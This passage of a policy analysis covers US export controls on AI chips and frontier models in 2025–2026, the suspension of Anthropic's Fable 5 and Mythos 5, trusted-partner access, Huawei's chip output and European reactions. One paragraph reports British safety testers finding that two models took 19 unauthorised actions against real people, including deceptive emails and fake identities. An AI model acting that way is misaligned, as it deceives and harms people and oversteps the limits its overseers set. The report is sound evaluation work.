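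The officials' decision may still have been reasonable given what they knew at the time. A credible company had warned them about the most capable cyber model on the market, and they may have suspected that China was already exploiting the problem. But they did not consult widely before acting. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

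### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered every foreigner and did not explain which intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

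Foreigners inside the United States are a harder problem, because the deemed-export rule covers them only if a company "releases" technology or source code to them. Fable 5's users receive only its answers, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

The government's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A user could extract some of the technology this way without ever seeing it. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. The rules still do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly. Even the Diffusion Rule's control on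 model weights would not have restricted such use.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the courts little reason to rule on the order.

### How access came back

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The general public |
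| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Approved US companies and agencies | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow | The general public worldwide |

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. The list included over 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

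Within two weeks, the government was in effect deciding access by employer rather than nationality. A French engineer at an approved company in New York could use Mythos 5, while an American at a company not on the list could not. Employment is much easier to check than nationality, since a company already knows who its staff are and can answer for what they do.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious uses of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

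Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and provide staff to help test them, along with computing power for government research. It had already tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which now block more harmless programming requests.

This resembles the bargain over chips in the Gulf, except that a company made the promises. Foreign users of Fable 5 regained access without their governments having to promise anything, but foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait. After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it was still "coordinating" with the government, in effect asking for permission, before readmitting its international Glasswing partners.

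### How trusted partners are chosen now

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. News that the administration had approved a broad launch came on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government's request, which involved no formal order, had delayed the public release by about two weeks.

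In mid-July the administration launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse where government and industry are to find and fix software flaws together. A CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited a person familiar with the plans as saying the White House would use the clearinghouse to decide which companies get new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

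The official was right on paper, because the executive order makes everything voluntary. But another official had told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that said no. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. That description may be too strong for a small developer whose models don't interest the NSA, but it seems about right for Anthropic and OpenAI.

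The administration finished its framework by the August deadline and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended meetings at the White House on 4 August, and from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in particular:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private. It also has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework clearly defines neither of the last two conditions.
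- The government can review a model for 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The framework does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

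With the limit on employees, a month's review could slow down research as well as sales, because developers use their unreleased models heavily for their own work.

Excluding open models makes some practical sense because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied. It also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Smaller American developers of open models are unsure whether to welcome the exclusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

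The administration has published neither the list of trusted partners nor the criteria for joining it. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, specified the security standards a data-centre company had to meet to become a validated end user. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that a place on the list might be one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

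### Whether allied governments can be admitted

Anyone abroad can use a model like Fable 5 once it is on general release. Access is uncertain for models that have not yet been released and for versions with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5. Allied governments might want these to defend their networks and to test the models for dangers.

Lutnick suggested at the G7 summit in France in June that "trusted partners" could have privileged access to the newest models. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warned that allies would then scramble for places on a list that Washington could change at will. The August framework left unclear whether a foreign government can be on the list. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the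 Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

Britain's experience is the best evidence of how this works in practice. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In July it tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which together took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary users were unlikely to see the same behaviour. Still, the British tests revealed behaviour in American models that Americans would want to know about.

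In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute new models before the United States had reviewed them. The stated reason was that both companies are American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. This security concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in American networks, but it justifies only a short delay, and a leak from the institute seems unlikely.

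The companies did not object. Anthropic limited the institute's access to its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

About two weeks later the administration reversed its position. Developers can again give the institute early access without displeasing the White House, according to a Telegraph report relayed on 12 October by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

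That was the latest reported change as of early December. British testers can see new models before release if the developers agree and Washington doesn't ask them to stop. The administration has published nothing that entitles Britain to this access or explains how Japan or the EU could get it. If a close intelligence ally with one of the world's most experienced testing bodies can lose its access through an informal request, other allies can hardly count on keeping theirs.

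### The case for control and the objections

The danger the government cites is real. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that checking and repairing the flaws such models find is now the slow part of cybersecurity. If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, the attackers can start at once, while the defenders still have many repairs to make. Even a few weeks' head start for hospitals and power companies could therefore prevent serious harm.

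Speed is the other strong argument. Amazon's chief executive raised his concerns on a Thursday and Commerce acted the next day, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months. Some critics of the June order accept that a government needs some way to act this fast. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases.

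But these arguments support a short pause, or a staged release to defenders, much more strongly than they support a ban on foreigners. The June order treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency, whereas the chip rules, despite their faults, never put Britain in the same group as China. The order also counted a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States as American, and a hostile government could still have used a stolen American account.

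The ban also cut off Glasswing's foreign partners, who maintain and protect code that Americans and people in other countries rely on. A flaw in that code is as dangerous in the United States as it is abroad. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the order was hindering legitimate defensive work. The order did not, however, require Anthropic to disconnect Americans. If developers could verify their users' identities, a future order could be narrower, although every customer would then have to prove who they are.

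Some of the secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to look harmless on them, and adversaries would learn which abilities worry the agency. Neither reason justifies keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret. A hospital in Toronto could know what security it needs to qualify without learning how the NSA tests models.

Without criteria, it is also hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security. The Center for American Progress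 imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the public might never find out under the present system if it did.

Developers may also tell the government less about their models if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown, according to Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. That would hurt officials, who depend on developers for most of what they know about a new model.

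Several critics have proposed ways to let the government act quickly but with less discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes to* recommends reviewing leading models jointly with allies, through the existing network of national safety institutes. Joint review would help allies the most, because their experts would see the evidence before their hospitals and banks lost access to a model. It would also be the slowest option in an emergency, unless the United States could act first and consult allies within days.

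## Does restricting sales protect or weaken the supplier's lead?

The United States can keep restricting its customers only if it keeps enough of them. Critics of the tiers think restrictions reduce American companies' sales and push buyers towards China. Defenders think the American lead is large enough to survive this, and that restrictions help preserve it. Both sides made forecasts in early 2025, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of them.

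### Who makes each case

The competitiveness argument is that sales abroad pay for the next generation of American chips, which keep the United States ahead and bring in more sales. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the Diffusion Rule would weaken this cycle by limiting sales to about 150 countries. It predicted that those countries would look for supply chains beyond the reach of American law, and that some would form closer technology ties with China. The essay said Brazil, India, Israel and the Emirates could find other sources of computing power.

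Chip companies, which had an interest in selling more chips, said much the same. Nvidia warned in January 2025 that the rule would squander America's technological advantage, and the Semiconductor Industry Association expected it to hand markets to competitors. The cloud company Oracle published a series of posts against the rule. According to CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company over the rule's limit for a single country.

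The security case for restricting sales is that fewer chips can leak to China if fewer are in circulation, and that the United States can supervise large clusters more easily if they stay in trusted countries. Scarcity also gives Washington bargaining power, because a country that wants more chips has to offer something for them, such as a break with Chinese suppliers. Barath Harithas, writing for CSIS, added that the rule would steer buyers towards American cloud companies, which would be expensive to leave because customers would have to move their data, retrain staff and rebuild software. He described this logic without fully endorsing it, and doubted that the arrangement would last.

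Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models would make Chinese models more attractive as a back-up. But he told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make the Trump administration reconsider.

Some defenders of the restrictions also have money at stake. Anthropic backed the Diffusion Rule in 2025 and asked for tighter limits on small orders. It competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they get fewer chips. The rule would have limited where the big American cloud companies could build, but limited their local rivals more. Brookings predicted that the approved companies would use their closeness to regulators to protect that advantage.

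### Whether Chinese suppliers can fill the gap

The claim that Chinese suppliers will backfill is the easiest to check, because Huawei, the main one, can do so only if it has spare chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Most are weaker than an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, which puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

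If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it could not quite fill the Diffusion Rule's allocation for two countries. The United States agreed to authorise 300,000 chips for Qatar. If these are all GB300s, they would provide about 750,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 85% of Huawei's annual output.

Huawei also has little reason to export while Chinese customers want more chips than it can make. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* ("Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell"; Huxiu, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said its Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand and that he had no plans for now to expand fully overseas. Asking prices for one model had risen 20% to 50% in two months. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that an older model had sold out too.

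Huawei has not given up on foreign customers altogether. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring in September. Four days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put its global rollout on hold. The Chinese government might still want a showcase data centre abroad for diplomatic reasons, which would need only a few thousand chips.

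Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

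Huawei's lower prices could threaten Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so buyers who only want to run models might find Huawei's chip good value. However, Huawei will make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, and Nvidia's better software offsets part of the price difference.

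In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out the site's electrical capacity, then estimated which chips Huawei would have installed. The total is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

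CSIS was right in early 2025 that Chinese companies could not soon replace Nvidia abroad. But the size of the gap between them and Nvidia is only partly evidence for tiered access. Epoch AI attributes the gap mostly to controls on advanced chipmaking machines and memory going into China. Limiting how many H100s Malaysia can buy does not slow Huawei's factories. The tiers matter because chips are smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 equals three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output.

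The same caution applies to where large clusters are built, because the industry as a whole met the Diffusion Rule's location limits before BIS published them.

### Lost sales and money for research

Nvidia's annual report divides revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The *Segment Information* gives these figures for financial years that end in late January:

| Customer's headquarters | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
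|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Everywhere else | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 |
| China's share | 20% | 19% | 9% |

Nvidia did lose business in China. If China had still made up 19% of Nvidia's sales in the last of these years, and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $27 billion more there. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls.

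But Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65% that year, and growth then accelerated. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The $27 billion probably overestimates lost sales, because Nvidia might not have had enough chips to fill the orders. When a supplier can sell everything it makes, refusing one customer mostly means serving the next one sooner. Nvidia seems to have been close to this position. It kept about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it was not cutting prices to find buyers, and its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If supply catches up with demand, each refusal will cost Nvidia more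 revenue.

Nvidia also had plenty of money for research. In the October quarter it spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, which include research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. That three-month return was slightly more than the company might have lost in China in a year. The argument about research doesn't fit Nvidia, the market leader, though it may apply better to a smaller chip company that depends on a few foreign customers.

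None of this tests Brookings' main forecast, which was about the middle group of countries, because those countries never faced the rule's caps. The last row of the table may understate their share of Nvidia's sales. Customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only 2% of revenue there, but Nvidia warns that the end customer may be in a different country from the buyer. If a Malaysian operator buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the chips can count as a sale to Taiwan.

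Revenue is also a poor measure of what worries Nvidia most, the loss of customers and software developers to rivals. In a quarterly report in August 2026, summarised by Huxiu, the company warned that its exclusion from China's data centres was helping rivals to win both. Developers who learn to write for Huawei's Ascend chips may keep doing so for years. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same commands for Nvidia and Huawei hardware, which makes switching easier. Nvidia has an interest in stressing this danger, but the mechanism is the same lock-in that CSIS expected to work in America's favour.

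### Chinese open-weight models

Customers can replace American models more easily than American chips, because they can download an open-weight model that neither the US government nor the model's developer can switch off.

Chinese open models were already popular by 2025. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. In the United States, Airbnb was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports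 that adoption of efficient open models is growing and that Chinese chips have begun to run popular ones. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it.

Access rules probably did not cause most of this shift to Chinese models, because foreign customers could use the leading American models freely until June 2026. American companies also adopted Chinese models, although no rule had cut them off from American ones. Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

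The June suspension gave customers another reason to keep a second supplier. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days later that it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios. An open Chinese model costs little to keep as that second option. A loss of customers could be attributed to the suspension itself only if use of Chinese models rose faster abroad than in the United States after June. Even this test is imperfect, since Americans lost access to the two models as well.

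Chip controls may have indirectly helped Chinese models compete with American ones. CSIS argued in 2025 that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently. Efficient models are cheaper to run, which makes them attractive abroad. However, Chinese developers would have wanted to cut costs even without the controls.

### The January 2026 rule for H200 chips

In January 2026 the administration made it easier for China to buy chips that some of America's partners needed permission to buy. BIS began reviewing exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory.

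To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and be able to move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from its memory. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops companies from designing a new chip for the Chinese market. The exporter has to meet several further conditions:

- It certifies that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and that the sale will not take up factory capacity needed for them.
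- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use there.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer screens its customers, secures the site and prevents unauthorised remote use. The exporter lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

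For example, if American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. That would equal more than half of Huawei's 2026 output.

The laboratory test also helps the government collect money. Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive 25% of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government instead charges a 25% tariff when the exporter brings the chips from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for testing. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses. It covers only chips in two narrow performance bands, which match the H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X. A company in an allied country also pays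 the tariff if its H200s pass through the United States.

### What is left of the tiers

The rule did not put China ahead of America's partners, but it made the order less clear. In December 2026 the position was as follows, leaving aside data centres with large Chinese customers:

| Buyer | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
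| Chinese company in China | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Licence needed, presumed denial |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed, presumed denial | Licence needed, presumed denial |

The last two rows are the strangest because a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for use in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur, although American officials could inspect the chips far more easily in Malaysia. BIS did not explain why, but it may not have wanted Chinese cloud companies to compete with American ones abroad.

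The main remaining difference between tiers is chip quality. Partners can buy the newest chips, sometimes only with permission, and China can't. At 8-bit precision, a GB300 does about two and a half times as much work as an H200, so a Chinese buyer could make up the difference by installing more H200s. That would take more electricity, which China has in abundance.

The administration says the conditions on sales protect national security. BIS says they should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, and Trump promised that sales would allow for "continued strong national security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also made a commercial argument in July 2025, when he defended sales of a weaker chip by saying that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

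*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Critics in Congress included Republicans such as Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who compared the chips to missiles and introduced a bill requiring 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS issued a licence. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wanted Congress to reverse the policy.

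Sales have so far neither kept China dependent on US chips nor done the harm critics feared, because few H200s have legally entered China. Huxiu reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and that Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had permission to sell. The Chinese government was a large part of the reason. Mayer Brown noted reports in January that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to avoid buying them unless necessary. Xu believes that Huawei has now overtaken Nvidia in China, though he gave no figures. The US rule allowing sales is still in force, so CFR's objection would become urgent if Beijing let the chips in.

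The rule allowing Chinese companies to apply for H200s may have reduced the United States' bargaining power with its partners somewhat. A government asked to follow G42 in cutting ties with Chinese suppliers can now point out that Chinese companies don't have to cut ties with anyone to apply. American officials can still offer that government newer chips, but this advantage will last only while the gap between chip generations remains large.

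### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to develop a few central points, because everyone gains from using the system that others already use. A government with legal authority over a central point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

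Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system banks use to send each other payment instructions. After 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Nearly all the factories that make advanced AI chips depend on American technology. The American government can use this dependence as a chokepoint by refusing licences. It can also use it as a panopticon, through the customer lists, remote-user disclosures and shipment reports that BIS demands. This information may turn out to be more useful than the refusals, because the government can get it without having to refuse anyone.

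Using this power also gives other countries a reason to stop depending on it. Russia and China have built their own payment systems since 2012, but these are still much smaller than SWIFT. Escaping American control over chips is harder because it requires factories that do not rely on American tools. As in the earlier bargaining example, a recipient will put up with a great deal while the rival has little to offer.

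CSIS listed three conditions for the American position to hold. Obeying the rules has to be less burdensome than switching, alternative systems have to remain too inefficient to be useful, and China has to progress more slowly than Washington fears. China, a large market, decided that dependence was too burdensome. It had the money and engineers to start replacing American chips, and after years of controls its government preferred to do so even when it could buy some again.

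For other countries, speeches about independence are weak evidence, and so is a second supplier that a customer hardly uses. It would be more convincing if:

- a company that could get American chips built a large data centre with Huawei's instead, especially if it paid more for the same performance
- Huawei exported a growing share of its output while Chinese customers were still waiting
- a group of countries ordered large numbers of chips from a factory outside the reach of American rules
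- customers moved important work away from American models after a suspension and stayed away once access returned

Researchers can look for the first of these after the November 2026 rule, because it singled out Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia but not some of their neighbours, such as the Philippines. If operators in those three countries start buying from Huawei and operators in the Philippines do not, the rule is a likely cause. If nobody switches in the next year or two, the rule may have done no harm, or Huawei may have had no chips to sell them.

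## How European governments reacted

European governments have protested twice against American limits on their access to AI. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule capped chip imports for 17 of the EU's 27 members, though the cap never stopped a sale. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, effective the same day. European officials nevertheless responded to both measures in almost the same words.

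### A single market split 10 to 17

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced the rule. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its technology and trade commissioners called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They argued that unlimited chip sales to the EU were in America's interest, and said they hoped to find a solution with the next administration. They did not threaten any action if the rule stayed.

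Members of the European Parliament complained that the US rule on AI chip exports divided EU countries into tiers and so interfered with the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They debated the issue with the Commission on 11 February, under a procedure that does not end in a resolution.

Davies, in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have on Europe?*, gives the example of a company that orders chips in Germany, which had no cap, and wants to take them to Austria, which had one. Under American rules this is a re-export, so the company would have needed a licence or an exemption. But goods move within the single market without customs checks, so BIS would have had to rely on companies to report themselves.

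The split also affected computers that EU countries share. The EU's joint supercomputing body had commissioned nine machines, five of them in capped countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. It planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Scientists in uncapped countries such as France and Germany can apply to use these machines, so the cap could have held back their research too. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, could not imagine a reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. Existing machines would have kept running, but he expected any new AI computing centre to be out of date within three years.

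### Poland

Poland was the largest of the 17 capped members, and its government took the rule as an insult. In 2022–23 it had the largest contracts for American arms of any ally, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), and it had bought 32 F-35 fighters. Poles could reasonably ask why Washington trusted them with stealth fighters but not with H100 chips. The comparison is imperfect because chips are much easier to divert than jets, but BIS never explained what was wrong with Poland's export controls.

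President Andrzej Duda said the United States had left Poland out of its group of most trusted friends and that this would harm the country. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, called the decision incomprehensible and asked the foreign minister to act urgently. His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it. One Polish AI entrepreneur wondered if the decision was the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

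The Polish government's requests were milder than its language. The news site Notes from Poland reported that Gawkowski wanted the United States to treat all EU members equally and that the embassy in Washington asked for an explanation.

Poland would have lost almost nothing at first. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said the country was using less than a tenth of its new limit. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025) puts Poland's stock at about 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres. The limit was looser than Standerski's comparison suggests, because it counted only chips that BIS licensed from 2025 onwards. Poland could have imported ten times its existing stock in three years.

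Poland's spending plans also fitted under the cap of 49,900 chips. The government intended to put 4.5 billion zloty, about €1.1 billion, into an AI fund in 2025. At CSIS's price for an H100, this would have bought roughly 43,000 chips if Poland had spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. Much of the money came from EU funds that Poland would have spent anyway, and not all of it was for AI.

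Poland could have lost more later. The EU wants to build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, according to CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*. If the chips were GB300s, one site would have 6 billion TPP. That is nearly four times what Poland could have imported under ordinary licences even after a government assurance, and more than the rule would have allowed a nationally approved company in 2027. Poland could probably have hosted such a site only if a company from the US or a favoured country ran it, or if BIS made an exception.

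Standerski pointed out that the limits ran to 2027, but a new American administration could change which countries they applied to at any time. This made it hard to plan public purchases of equipment that takes years to order and install. The uncertainty began the day BIS published the rule, even though nobody had reached a cap.

### The Baltic states, Portugal and Switzerland

CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, described Poland and the Baltic states as deeply concerned and, by some accounts, furious. It wanted President Trump to announce their promotion to the top tier at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 and, if there was a genuine problem, to publish the security standards they had to meet. The proposal also suited American companies, since Google and Microsoft were both investing in the region. One of the proposal's two authors had held policy jobs at both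 companies.

Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told Davies that Portugal would not be buying big data centres at this point but might in five years, so the country seemed to have little to lose from the cap. Nine months later, in October 2025, the British company Nscale announced about 12,600 GB300s for Sines, on the Portuguese coast, to serve Microsoft. Portugal's cap for all three years would have been 13,200. Nscale might have avoided the cap by applying for approval as a company from a favoured country, but a Portuguese company could not have done so.

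Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Commission's protest did not cover it. Wójtowicz and Zaręba considered its omission from the favoured list as questionable as Israel's. Switzerland also had more at stake than Poland in the short term. Its Alps supercomputer, which opened in September 2024, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Replacing it with the same number of chips would have used a fifth of the Swiss cap, or much more if the chips were newer.

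### The response to the June 2026 suspension

The Commission first responded to the suspension by saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. A day later, Virkkunen again called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She added that the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

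The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, saw the ban as a defence problem because the most capable models now help to run drones and counter-drone systems.

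The EU negotiated with both the White House and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). It particularly wanted Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The EU and Anthropic had agreed to this in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but the suspension came before ENISA got access. ENISA began testing the model in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

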